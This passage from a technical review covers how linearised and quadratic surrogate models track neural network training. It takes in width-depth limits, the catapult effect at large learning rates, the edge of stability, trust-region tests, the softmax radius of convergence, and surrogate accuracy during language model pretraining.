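The quadratic model's kernel changes in the wrong direction. At m = 100 it rises to 0.575, while the network's falls to 0.562. Without the pairing, K₃ starts at a random value with standard deviation 0.52/m, which would shift the kernel up or down by about 0.9/m in a typical network. This shift is comparable to the cubic term's effect.

### Letting width and depth grow together

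One way to take both limits is to make the network much wider than it is deep. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study ReLU networks for which L/m is essentially zero and the kernel is deterministic. As depth grows, the normalised kernel still approaches a constant matrix, and the fully trained predictor no longer distinguishes between inputs outside the training set. They prove that scaling the depth and the stopping time with the size of the data set keeps the output well behaved.

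Residual connections offer another way. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, analyse networks without activations whose layers compute

Y_l = Y_{l−1} + W_l Y_{l−1}/√L

where the entries of W_l start with variance 1/m. Each layer now multiplies the squared length of the signal by a factor whose variance is only about 4/(Lm). Over L layers the variances add up to about 4/m at any depth, compared with 5L/m for the plain ReLU network. The ratio L/m no longer appears.

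Zhang and Hayou train such a network on one example, keeping the first and last layers fixed. After one gradient step from a random start, the output converges in probability to ηyq₀e, where η is the learning rate, y the target, q₀ the squared input length divided by the input dimension, and e ≈ 2.718. This limit does not depend on the order in which width and depth grow. The linearised model gives the same output after one step, because the starting kernel tends to q₀e. But with the paper's output scale of 1/m, the first step changes the kernel by an amount that does not vanish as width grows, so the network and its linearised model differ from the second step on.

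The mean square of the output behaves differently. At any fixed width it diverges after one step as the depth grows, because of extremely rare starting weights. In the proof, the probability of such weights falls roughly as exp(−L²/(8m)), but the squared output that they produce grows almost as fast as exp(L²/m). Clipping the gradient, which caps the length of each step, removes the problem. For any fixed number of clipped steps, Zhang and Hayou prove that the root-mean-square distance from the limit is at most

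C (m^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2))

where C does not depend on width or depth. To measure the rates, they trained networks on 128 synthetic examples for up to 15 steps, varying one dimension while holding the other at 12,288. The error fell as about m^(−1/2) with width and about L^(−1) with depth, so the depth part of the bound is probably loose. These rates give the distance to the infinite-size network, whose kernel moves, and not to a Taylor model of the finite one.

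Other recent work scales the added part of each layer by 1/L instead of 1/√L, which leads to a different infinite-depth limit. Zhang and Hayou report that Chizat's *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) takes the depth to infinity at fixed width under this scaling, and that Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) prove that the width and depth limits can be taken in either order during training. With the 1/√L scaling, the corresponding proof covers only linear networks. In Zhang and Hayou's experiments with ReLU, tanh and three other activations, at sizes up to 256, the outputs for different width-to-depth ratios converge to a common value in every case.

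## Large learning rates

Most results on how closely a surrogate follows training assume gradient flow or small steps, but practical training takes large steps. Above a certain learning rate, the linearised model diverges even when the network it approximates trains successfully, and making the network wider does not remove this discrepancy.

### The stability limit

Each step of gradient descent on the linearised model under the squared loss multiplies the residuals by I − (η/n)K. The component of the residuals along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue λ_i is multiplied by 1 − ηλ_i. It shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ_i. The largest eigenvalue, which is the sharpness λ of the linearised model's loss, gives the strictest condition, so gradient descent converges if η < 2/λ and diverges if η > 2/λ. At η = 2.1/λ, the component along the top eigenvector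 is multiplied by −1.1, so it changes sign at every step and is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

The same limit holds for any convex quadratic loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At a rate of 0.11, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.89 in the shallow direction, where the weights converge, and by −1.2 in the steep direction, where they diverge. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/λ, or 3.8/λ for β = 0.9.

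A linearised model can also overestimate the largest stable learning rate. In the one-weight example with output e^w and target 2, the linearised model has sharpness 1, so gradient descent on it converges at any learning rate η below 2. The true loss has a second derivative of 4 at its minimum, so gradient descent can settle there only if η is below 0.5. The quadratic model has sharpness 3 at its nearby minimum, so the limit there is 2/3.

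### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that wide networks often survive learning rates well above the limit. They explained this with a two-layer network that has no activation function and a single training example with input 1 and target 0:

f = (1/√m) Σ_r u_r v_r

Both layers train. The output contains only products of two weights, so its second-order expansion is exact and the network is its own quadratic model. The tangent kernel is a single number, K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which is about 2 for standard Gaussian starting weights. Substituting one gradient step into f and K gives, with no approximation,

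f_{t+1} = (1 − ηK_t + η²f_t²/m) f_t

K_{t+1} = K_t − (ηf_t²/m)(4 − ηK_t)

At infinite width the terms containing 1/m vanish, leaving the equations of the linearised model. At finite width, if η lies between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀, the output first grows as it would in the linearised model. Once f² is comparable to m, K starts to fall, according to the second equation. When ηK falls below 2, the output starts to shrink and training converges. The table shows the results of these equations for m = 10,000, K₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.5.

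| Step | Loss of the network | K | Loss of the linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 4 | 125 | 1.99 | 128 |
| 6 | 1,360 | 1.80 | 2,048 |
| 7 | 1,610 | 1.27 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 52 | 0.26 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.18 | 524,288 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.15 | infinite |

The loss falls sharply once K drops below 2/η = 1.33, and the final minimum is about 13 times flatter than the starting point. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η exceeds 4/K₀, K increases under the second equation instead of decreasing, and the loss diverges.

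The output has to grow by a factor of about √m before K changes noticeably. This takes roughly ln√m / ln(ηK₀ − 1) steps, or about 7 in the example and 13 for m = 10⁸. During the catapult, the length of the weight vector, √(mK), falls from 141 to 39, so the weights move a distance of at least 100, compared with a distance of order one in the lazy regime. The weights therefore leave any ball of fixed radius in which the remainder bounds apply. Lewkowycz and colleagues add that no finite number of 1/m corrections to the linearised model can describe the catapult, because all the terms become comparable in size.

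They tested the predictions on deep networks trained with the squared loss, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. K stayed constant early in training when the learning rate was below the limit, while at higher rates the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and K fell below 2/η. The largest usable rate for ReLU networks was about 12/K₀ rather than the predicted 4/K₀. They also found that the network becomes nearly linear again after the catapult. When they linearised a ReLU network with one hidden layer at step 10 instead of step 0, the linearised model matched the network's accuracy for rates up to about 4/K₀.

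With a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from rates above 2/K₀. Part of that advantage is that larger rates cover more distance in the same number of steps. When Lewkowycz and colleagues kept η times the number of steps constant across rates, a convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum rate. A wide residual network still did best above 2/K₀ after they lowered the rate at the end of training to equalise the noise from random batches.

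The catapult can also occur with losses other than the squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes one for deep linear classifiers trained with logistic and exponential losses, under conditions on how separable the data are.

### The quadratic model of a ReLU network

Zhu, Liu, Radhakrishnan and Belkin proved that the quadratic model of a two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained, goes through the same catapult. As explained earlier, this expansion is exact apart from neurons switching on or off. For a single input x, the quadratic model is therefore a two-layer linear network made up of the neurons that were active initially. Write g for its output, y for the target and c = ‖x‖²/(md), where d is the input dimension. Then

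g_{t+1} − y = (1 − ηK_t + cη²(g_t − y)g_t)(g_t − y)

K_{t+1} = K_t − cη(g_t − y)²(4g_t/(g_t − y) − ηK_t)

When y = 0, these are the equations of Lewkowycz and colleagues, with c in place of 1/m. A non-zero target makes little difference once g is large, because g/(g − y) is then close to 1.

To follow the dynamics, Zhu and colleagues use the rescaled quantities p = cη²(g − y)² for the loss and a = ηK for the kernel. Up to small terms that contain the target,

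p_{t+1} = (1 − a_t + p_t)² p_t

a_{t+1} = a_t − p_t(4 − a_t)

At the start, p is of order 1/m and a lies between 2 and 4. The multiplier (1 − a)² is above one, so p grows exponentially while a barely changes. Once p is no longer small, a begins to fall, which brings the multiplier below one, and p shrinks back to order 1/m. After that, a stays below 2 and the loss decays as it does in a linear model.

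Their theorem covers rates from (2 + ε)/K₀ to (4 − ε)/K₀, where ε is of order log m/√m. With high probability, the loss rises to at least order m(ηK₀ − 2)²/log m and then returns to order one. For the values in the table, this expression is about 1,100, and the loss peaks at 1,610. The range of rates does not vanish as the width grows. Inside a fixed ball, the difference between the quadratic and linearised models shrinks as 1/√m, but at rates in this range the linearised model diverges while the quadratic model converges, however wide the network is.

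With several training examples, the theorem assumes one-dimensional inputs. The kernel then has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, one for the positive inputs and one for the negative inputs, and each can have its own catapult. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 128 examples with the quadratic model of a 5,000-neuron network. The predicted learning-rate thresholds were 0.37 and 0.39. Below 0.37 both eigenvalues stayed nearly constant, between the thresholds only the larger one fell, and above 0.39 both fell. The ReLU network behaved almost identically.

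Zhu and colleagues then compared test losses on images, spoken digits and news text, using fully connected networks of width 5,000 and convolutional networks of width 1,000. At learning rates below 2/K₀, the network, its quadratic model and its linearised model had nearly the same test loss. Above 2/K₀, the linearised model diverged, while the other two reached lower test losses than at any rate below 2/K₀. The quadratic models have so many parameters that the experiments used only 128 to 256 training examples, which limits the evidence. The reported test losses are also the best reached during training.

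### When a quadratic model must converge

Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, give a short argument that covers more models. Suppose that doubling all the weights θ multiplies the output z by four, as in the two-layer linear network. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives θ·∇z = 2z. For a single example with target 0, one gradient step changes the squared length of the weights to

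‖θ_{t+1}‖² = ‖θ_t‖² + ηz_t²(ηK_t − 4)

The weights therefore shrink whenever ηK_t < 4. If the kernel satisfies K ≤ C‖θ‖² for some constant C, choosing η < 4/(C‖θ₀‖²) guarantees that they shrink at the first step. This lowers the upper bound on K, so they keep shrinking at every later step. Because the weights stay bounded, the loss cannot diverge. A catapult with guaranteed convergence occurs for rates between 2/K₀ and 4/(C‖θ₀‖²).

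The upper limit depends on the model:

- For a pure quadratic output z = (ζ/2)θᵀψθ, where ψ is a fixed symmetric matrix and ζ a small constant, it is 4/(ζ²‖θ₀‖²λ_max(ψ²)).
- If a linear term φ·θ with ψφ = 0 accompanies the quadratic one, it is 4/(2‖φ‖² + ζ²λ_max(ψ²)(‖θ₀‖² + (φ·θ₀)²/‖φ‖²)).
- For a two-layer network whose activation has slope a₊ for positive inputs and a smaller positive slope a₋ for negative ones, it is 4m/(a₊²‖θ₀‖²).
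- For a two-layer ReLU network it is 4/K₀, by a separate argument, because the previous formula leaves an empty range on average.

These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. Meltzer and Liu trained a pure quadratic model with 1,000 weights and eigenvalues of ψ spread over ±[1, 2]. For that model the guarantee covers ηK₀ from 2 to about 2.3, but training converged up to 4. A network with slopes 1 and 1/2 converged at ηK₀ = 4.5, where its weights grew for a while before shrinking.

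For ReLU networks, the weight norm fell when ηK₀ was below about 4, but at larger learning rates it could end above its starting value. In a network of width 1,024 trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, larger rates also left fewer neurons active on each input. Meltzer and Liu conjecture that this sparsity explains why these networks still predict well. They leave open a proof that ReLU networks converge at learning rates between 4/K₀ and 12/K₀.

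### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

A catapult starts with a learning rate that is too large for the initial sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, the sharpness usually starts below 2/η and rises until it reaches that value. They call this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then hovers at or just above 2/η. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down over short periods but falls over long ones.

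For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, following gradient flow raised the sharpness from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

A linearised model cannot sharpen under the squared loss, because its loss Hessian never changes. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks; they found more in deeper networks and with larger data sets. With cross-entropy, the sharpness often drops at the end of training, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs vanishes as predictions become confident. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, and smaller batches tend to give lower sharpness.

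Cohen and colleagues tested the local quadratic model of the loss on a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At chosen steps they replaced the true loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around the current weights and continued gradient descent at the same learning rate.

| Loss | Learning rate | Switches before the edge of stability | Switches at the edge |
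|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2/60 | steps 200, 400, 600 | steps 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Squared | 2/200 | steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | steps 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 |

After the early switches, the loss curves of the Taylor model and the network almost coincided. After the late switches, the Taylor model quickly diverged while the network continued to improve. One might have expected the Taylor model to stay useful for many steps, since the sharpness is only slightly above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple change, such as ignoring one direction, might fix the Taylor model.

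### What the quadratic model of the outputs reproduces

By contrast, the sharpness of the quadratic model of the outputs can change, because its squared loss is a polynomial of degree four in the weights. In the two-layer linear network above, K cannot rise while ηK is below 4, so the network shows the catapult but no sharpening. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) showed that other quadratic models do sharpen.

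Agarwala and colleagues' smallest model has two weights, one training example and the loss z²/2, with z = ½θᵀQθ. The two-layer linear network corresponds to a Q with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, but they use eigenvalues 1 and −ε, with ε small. Under gradient flow, the part of the squared gradient of z along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ω changes at the rate −2zω times its size, so it grows whenever z and ω have opposite signs. For suitable starting weights and learning rates, they prove that the top kernel eigenvalue converges to a value at most order ε below 2/η. The predicted limit is (2 − ε/2)/η, or 1.9975/η for ε = 0.005.

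Quadratic models in higher dimensions need no special structure to reach the edge of stability. In models with 60 outputs, 120 weights, and randomly drawn first and second derivatives, sharpness increased more when the initial residuals were larger. It settled near 2/η once the residuals were large enough to make the second-order part of each step comparable to the first-order part. The edge of stability is therefore not peculiar to neural networks.

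Quadratic models match particular networks less completely. Agarwala and colleagues expanded the outputs of a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. When they expanded around the starting weights, the quadratic model tracked the loss for about 1,000 steps and then failed to reproduce the edge of stability. When they expanded close to the point where the sharpness first reaches 2/η, the model reproduced the first crossing and the eventual oscillation around 2/η, but not the size or period of the oscillations in between. Adding the third-order term brought both closer to the real network's, though differences remained.

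### Why stability returns

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* what prevents divergence at the edge of stability. Let S be the sharpness and q the corresponding unit eigenvector of the Hessian. The quadratic approximation of the loss has a constant Hessian, so S cannot change. For a displacement p along q, the next term in the expansion of the gradient is ½p²∇³L(q, q). By the formula for the derivative of an eigenvalue, ∇³L(q, q) equals ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so an oscillation along q pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The push depends on p², so it does not cancel when p changes sign.

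Write s for the excess S − 2/η, α = −∇L·∇S for the rate at which the loss gradient drives the sharpness up, and β = ‖∇S‖². In simplified form,

p_{t+1} = −(1 + ηs_t) p_t

s_{t+1} = s_t + η(α − ½βp_t²)

While p is small, s rises steadily. Once s is positive, p flips sign at every step and grows, by 2% a step when the sharpness is 1% above the limit. When |p| exceeds √(2α/β), s starts to fall. After s becomes negative, p shrinks and the cycle starts again. Without the cubic term, α and β are zero, s never changes, and p grows without bound, as happened in the Taylor model of Cohen and colleagues after the late switches.

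Damian and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η. This is consistent with an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which the sharpness began rising towards the new limit as soon as they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The theory assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable. It also assumes that α is positive, so it explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η but not why it rises.

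The quadratic model of the outputs contains most of the cubic term. For one weight and the squared loss,

L‴ = 3f′f″ + (f − y)f‴

and the model omits only the last part, which vanishes as the residual does. In the one-weight example with η = 0.55, gradient descent from w = 0 settles into a cycle between 0.479 and 0.821 instead of reaching the minimum at 0.693. The midpoint, 0.650, lies on the flatter side, where the second derivative is 3.5, below 2/η = 3.64. The second-order Taylor model of the loss at the minimum has a multiplier of −1.2 and diverges. The outputs' quadratic model, expanded at the same point, has a cycle that is 12% narrower than the true one. Its cubic coefficient is exact, but its fourth derivative is 12 instead of 28.

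### Cycles, bifurcations and central flows

The change from a resting point to a cycle as η crosses 0.5 is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in behaviour at a threshold. For one weight, a standard calculation shows that a small stable cycle appears just above η = 2/L″ if 3(L‴)² > L″L⁗ at the minimum. The example satisfies this condition, since the left side is 432 and the right side is 112. For a purely quadratic loss, both sides are zero and there is no such cycle.

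Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which gradient descent ends at a sharpness just below 2/η, and proved why this happens for a large region of starting points. They also observed bifurcations like those in neural networks. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses bifurcation theory as its general approach. *Product-stability* (2026) covers provable convergence at the edge of stability, and *Gradient descent with large step sizes* (2025) covers chaos and fractal regions of convergence.

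Another approach averages out the oscillation. In the equations of Damian and colleagues, the first-order force along q reverses at every step and cancels, leaving an average movement of −η(∇L + ½p²∇S). The sharpness stays at 2/η only if p² = 2α/β on average, which determines the size of the correction without following individual oscillations. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) uses this kind of averaging to derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the optimiser's time-averaged path. In experiments, central flows accurately predicted the long-term training paths of neural networks.

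A central flow uses the true loss and its derivatives at every point on the path, unlike a surrogate with fixed polynomial coefficients. This takes a lot of computation, so the paper computes the flow only for small networks on small data sets. The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. It is generally more accurate for the squared loss than for cross-entropy, and its accuracy may be poor for networks with ReLU or other non-smooth parts.

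## Quadratic models of the loss around the current weights

An expansion at the starting weights has to cover the whole of training. An expansion at the current weights w only has to cover the next stretch of steps, because the optimiser can build a new one afterwards. Write s for the change in the weights from w, g for the gradient of the loss at w and H for the loss Hessian there. The local quadratic model is

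q(s) = L(w) + g·s + ½ sᵀHs

How far s can go before q stops describing the loss depends on how fast the Hessian changes.

### The cubic bound

Taylor's theorem, with the remainder written as an integral, gives

L(w + s) − q(s) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) sᵀ[H(w + ts) − H(w)]s dt

If the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant M, the difference in brackets has norm at most Mt‖s‖, so the integrand is at most Mt(1 − t)‖s‖³. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, and therefore

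|L(w + s) − q(s)| ≤ (M/6)‖s‖³

Halving the step divides the bound by eight. M only has to hold on the segment from w to w + s.

In the one-weight example with output e^w and target 2, the quadratic model of the loss for a step s from w = 0 is the line ½ − s. The third derivative of the loss is 4e^{2w} − 2e^w, which is below 2.68 for w between 0 and 0.1. For a step of 0.1, the error bound is 0.00045 and the actual error is 0.00036. For a step of 1, the bound is 4.0 and the actual error is 0.76, which is more than the initial loss of 0.5.

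L(w + s) is at most q(s) + (M/6)‖s‖³, so a step that minimises this sum cannot raise the loss. Cubic-regularised Newton methods, such as the one Fang and colleagues study, use this bound. For a large network M is unknown, so practical methods check the model during training.

### Testing a step against the model

Trust-region methods take a step, measure the loss again and compute

ρ = (L(w) − L(w + s)) / (L(w) − q(s))

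which is the actual decrease divided by the predicted one. A common rule enlarges the allowed step when ρ is above ¾, shrinks it when ρ is below ¼, and goes back to w if the loss has risen. Here is the rule applied to the example at w = 0.

| Step | Predicted decrease | Actual decrease | ρ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.996 | enlarge |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.88 | enlarge |
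| 1 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.24 | shrink |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.371 | −0.31 | go back and shrink |

Shrinking the step works because the model's error is at most cubic in the step length. For a short step along −g, the predicted decrease is about ‖g‖‖s‖, so ρ differs from 1 by at most about M‖s‖²/(6‖g‖). A short enough step therefore always passes the test on ρ, unless the gradient is zero.

The quadratic model predicts the decrease in loss for any optimiser's update. If the update is −ηu, the predicted decrease is ηg·u − ½η²uᵀHu. *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method* (2024) uses this formula to argue that terms up to second order suffice at the small learning rates used for large models. When the curvature along u is positive, the predicted decrease is largest at η = g·u/(uᵀHu).

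A step that passes this test is not always the best one for the rest of the run. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained with Muon, an optimiser that replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a nearly orthogonal matrix. They raised the learning rate at saved checkpoints of language models with 22 and 130 million parameters. The loss could rise at first and still be lower at the end of the schedule. A trust-region rule would have rejected a step that raised the loss this way.

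### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

If every eigenvalue of H is positive, the Newton step −H⁻¹g minimises q. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i, it moves the weights by −g_i/λ_i, where g_i is the gradient's component in that direction. If λ_i is negative, the step goes uphill in that direction. If λ_i is positive but tiny, the step can be very long. For example, if g_i is 0.001 and λ_i is 10⁻⁶, the step has length 1,000, and the cubic bound is too loose to be useful at that distance.

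Damping adds a penalty ½μ‖s‖² to the model, which changes the movement along eigenvector i to −g_i/(λ_i + μ). With μ = 0.01, the step in the last example shrinks from 1,000 to 0.1, while a step along a direction with eigenvalue 10 shrinks by only about 0.1%. If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the damped model still has a minimum when μ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative one. An optimiser can raise μ when ρ is low and reduce it when ρ is high, which serves the same purpose as changing the allowed step length.

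Replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G removes negative curvature without any damping, though the tiny eigenvalues remain. The cost is an error of lower order. If q_G is the quadratic model built with G, then

|L(w + s) − q_G(s)| ≤ ½‖H − G‖‖s‖² + (M/6)‖s‖³

In the example, H is 0 and G is 1. For a step of 0.1, the error of q_G is about 13 times that of q. For a step of 1, the error is 0.26 for q_G and 0.76 for q. So G is usually preferred mainly because it gives a model with a sensible minimum, not for its accuracy close to w.

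Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how well a language model trains when each step is based on a quadratic model of the loss. At every outer step they linearised a model of 150 million parameters around its current weights and expanded the cross-entropy to second order. They minimised the result approximately with Muon, then searched along the line from the current weights to that minimiser for the point with the lowest true loss. This reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 outer steps, while SOAP, a strong optimiser that approximates second-order information, took 292 steps to reach the same loss. The comparison used very large batches and measured the number of steps rather than the total computation.

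They found that training with the quadratic surrogate was stable only with a line search. When they kept the full cross-entropy on the linearised network, training worked about equally well and needed no line search. One possible reason is that the quadratic expansion of the cross-entropy can badly underestimate the loss after a long step, as the next calculation shows.

### The radius set by softmax

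Suppose that a step moves the weights a distance t in a fixed direction and that the logits respond linearly, so logit k becomes z_k + a_k t. For an example of class y, the cross-entropy is

ℓ(t) = −z_y − a_y t + log F(t), with F(t) = Σ_k e^{z_k} e^{a_k t}

For real t every term of F is positive, so ℓ is smooth. But a Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest singularity in the complex plane, and log F has a singularity wherever F is zero. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) uses this to derive a limit on the step. Let t = b + ic, and let Δ be the largest a_k minus the smallest. Term k of F is then a positive number times e^{ia_k c}, so its angle in the complex plane is a_k c. If |c| < π/Δ, these angles span less than π, so all the terms lie in the same open half-plane and cannot sum to zero. Every zero of F is therefore at least π/Δ from the origin, and the Taylor series converges for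 |t| < π/Δ.

For two classes whose logits differ by δ, the exact radius is √(δ² + π²)/Δ, which equals π/Δ when the logits are equal. The guaranteed radius is 0.314 for Δ = 10 and 0.104 for Δ = 30. A learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of norm 10 give a step of length 0.1, which is about a third of the radius for Δ = 10 and nearly all of it for Δ = 30.

For example, with two tied classes and Δ = 1, F is proportional to 1 + e^t and the radius of convergence is 3.14. The table gives the error of the Taylor polynomial of log(1 + e^t).

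| Order of the polynomial | Error at t = 2 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.066 | +0.68 |
| 4 | −0.017 | −0.66 |
| 6 | +0.005 | +0.76 |
| 8 | −0.002 | −0.96 |
| 10 | +0.0005 | +1.28 |

Inside the radius each extra term helps, and outside it the extra terms eventually make things worse.

The error of a quadratic model can still be bounded beyond the radius of convergence, because the model stops at second order and does not need the rest of the series to converge. Sao's conclusion that descent guarantees based on Taylor models lose validity beyond the radius is therefore too strong for quadratic models. Sao's own appendix shows that the third derivative of log F never exceeds Δ³/(6√3) in size. With that value as M, the cubic bound limits the error of the second-order expansion of log F to Δ³|t|³/(36√3) at every real t, including those outside the radius. (The paper prints twice this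 figure.) At t = π/Δ the bound is about 0.5, a large error for most losses, so π/Δ is a reasonable estimate of where the quadratic model becomes unreliable, but not a strict limit.

The quadratic can be inaccurate even where the Taylor series converges. If a network classifies a two-class example correctly with a margin of 10, a step that reduces the margin to zero has length 10 in units of 1/Δ, just inside the exact convergence radius of 10.5. The true loss rises to 0.69, but the quadratic model predicts 0.003 because the second derivative of the loss at a margin of 10 is only 0.00005. For a tied example, the quadratic overestimates the loss, as the first row of the table shows. Damian and colleagues found that the quadratic often over- or underestimated the loss along the steepest direction for ResNet-18 and for models trained with the logistic loss.

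Sao measures step length as a multiple r of π/Δ, using the largest Δ over the examples. He trained six small architectures to convergence, then took a single gradient step from each with r between 0.01 and 100. None failed below r = 1, and most collapsed between 1 and 10. Steps in 20 random directions gave a similar transition. Dividing the logits by a temperature should multiply the radius by that temperature. Rescaling the steps accordingly cut the standard deviation of the collapse points from 0.992 to 0.164.

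Sao also built a controller that caps each update at r = 1. In a test where the learning rate suddenly jumped by a factor of 10,000, a small transformer finished at 95.3% accuracy with the controller and 38.7% with gradient clipping. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 whose step length was always set to r = 1 reached 85.3% after ten epochs, compared with 82.6% for the best fixed learning rate. At r = 4 the median was 72.1%. All of these networks are small and have few classes. Nobody knows whether language models, with tens of thousands of classes, train at r far above 1.

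### A chain of quadratics through pretraining

Meterez and colleagues measured how long such surrogates stay accurate in the pretraining experiment described earlier. They trained the 150-million-parameter model with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens and the best learning rate for each batch size. The learning rate rose for the first tenth of the run and then decayed along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

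They started from the weights saved after each tenth of the run and trained for another tenth on either the cross-entropy loss of the linearised network or the second-order expansion of that loss, whose curvature matrix is G. They carried over Adam's internal state and kept the same learning-rate schedule. They then averaged the weights over the last 4% of tokens, put them into the real network, and compared its loss with the original run's.

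The table shows how long the surrogate run's decrease in loss stayed within 10% of the true decrease, as a percentage of the full run. The maximum is 10 because each continuation lasts 10% of the full run.

| Batch size | Surrogate | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% | From final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
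| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

At a batch size of 1,024, the whole run has about 2,900 steps, so 0.3% of the run is roughly nine steps and 10% is 290. At a batch size of 1, 10% is about 290,000 steps, which is a very long time for a fixed quadratic to stay accurate.

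The tolerance is strict, because it is a fraction of the decrease and the loss falls slowly late in the run. Even so, the late success does not prove that the loss has become more quadratic, because the learning rate is also falling, which keeps the weights closer to the expansion point. Meterez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate after warm-up, and the surrogates tracked the original run very poorly, which they suspect is due to the edge of stability.

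### Does this conflict with the edge of stability?

Cohen and colleagues found that the second-order Taylor model of the loss diverges soon after training reaches the edge of stability. The pretraining tests differed from theirs in almost every respect, so the pretraining results do not necessarily contradict this finding.

| Test | Curvature | Batches | Expansion point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
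| Cohen and colleagues | Full Hessian | All 5,000 images | Fixed | Accurate before the edge, diverges at it |
| *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* | Full Hessian, with and without damping | Random | Fixed | Diverges without damping; with it, often stable only up to about the training rate |
| Meterez and colleagues | G | Random, 1 to 1,024 sequences | Renewed every 10% of the run | Accurate for up to 10% of the run, late in training |
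| Abreu and colleagues | G | Random, up to 240 million tokens per outer step | Renewed at every outer step | Trains well with a line search |

A quadratic model can fail because of the curvature matrix it uses. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues throughout. After warm-up, the most negative was less than a tenth the size of the most positive, but the undamped quadratic still diverges at any learning rate. Damping equal to the size of the most negative eigenvalue prevents this divergence, and so does using G instead of the Hessian.

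Neither remedy helps when the positive curvature is too large for the learning rate. In one damped run, the quadratic was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Meterez and colleagues froze Adam's rescaling of the gradient and varied the learning rate and batch size on their G-based quadratic. They also found that most of training happens within a factor of two of the stability boundary.

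Batch noise lowers that boundary. For example, a one-weight problem might have two equally likely examples, with losses ½w² and (3/2)w². The average curvature is 2, so gradient descent on both examples is stable up to η = 1. With one random example per step, each step multiplies w by 1 − η or 1 − 3η. The average squared multiplier is 1 − 4η + 5η², which exceeds 1 when η is above 0.8, so w² then grows on average. In the pretraining runs with batches of 1 and 64, the boundary depended mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as expected if noise sets it. With batches of 1,024, it depended on the learning rate alone.

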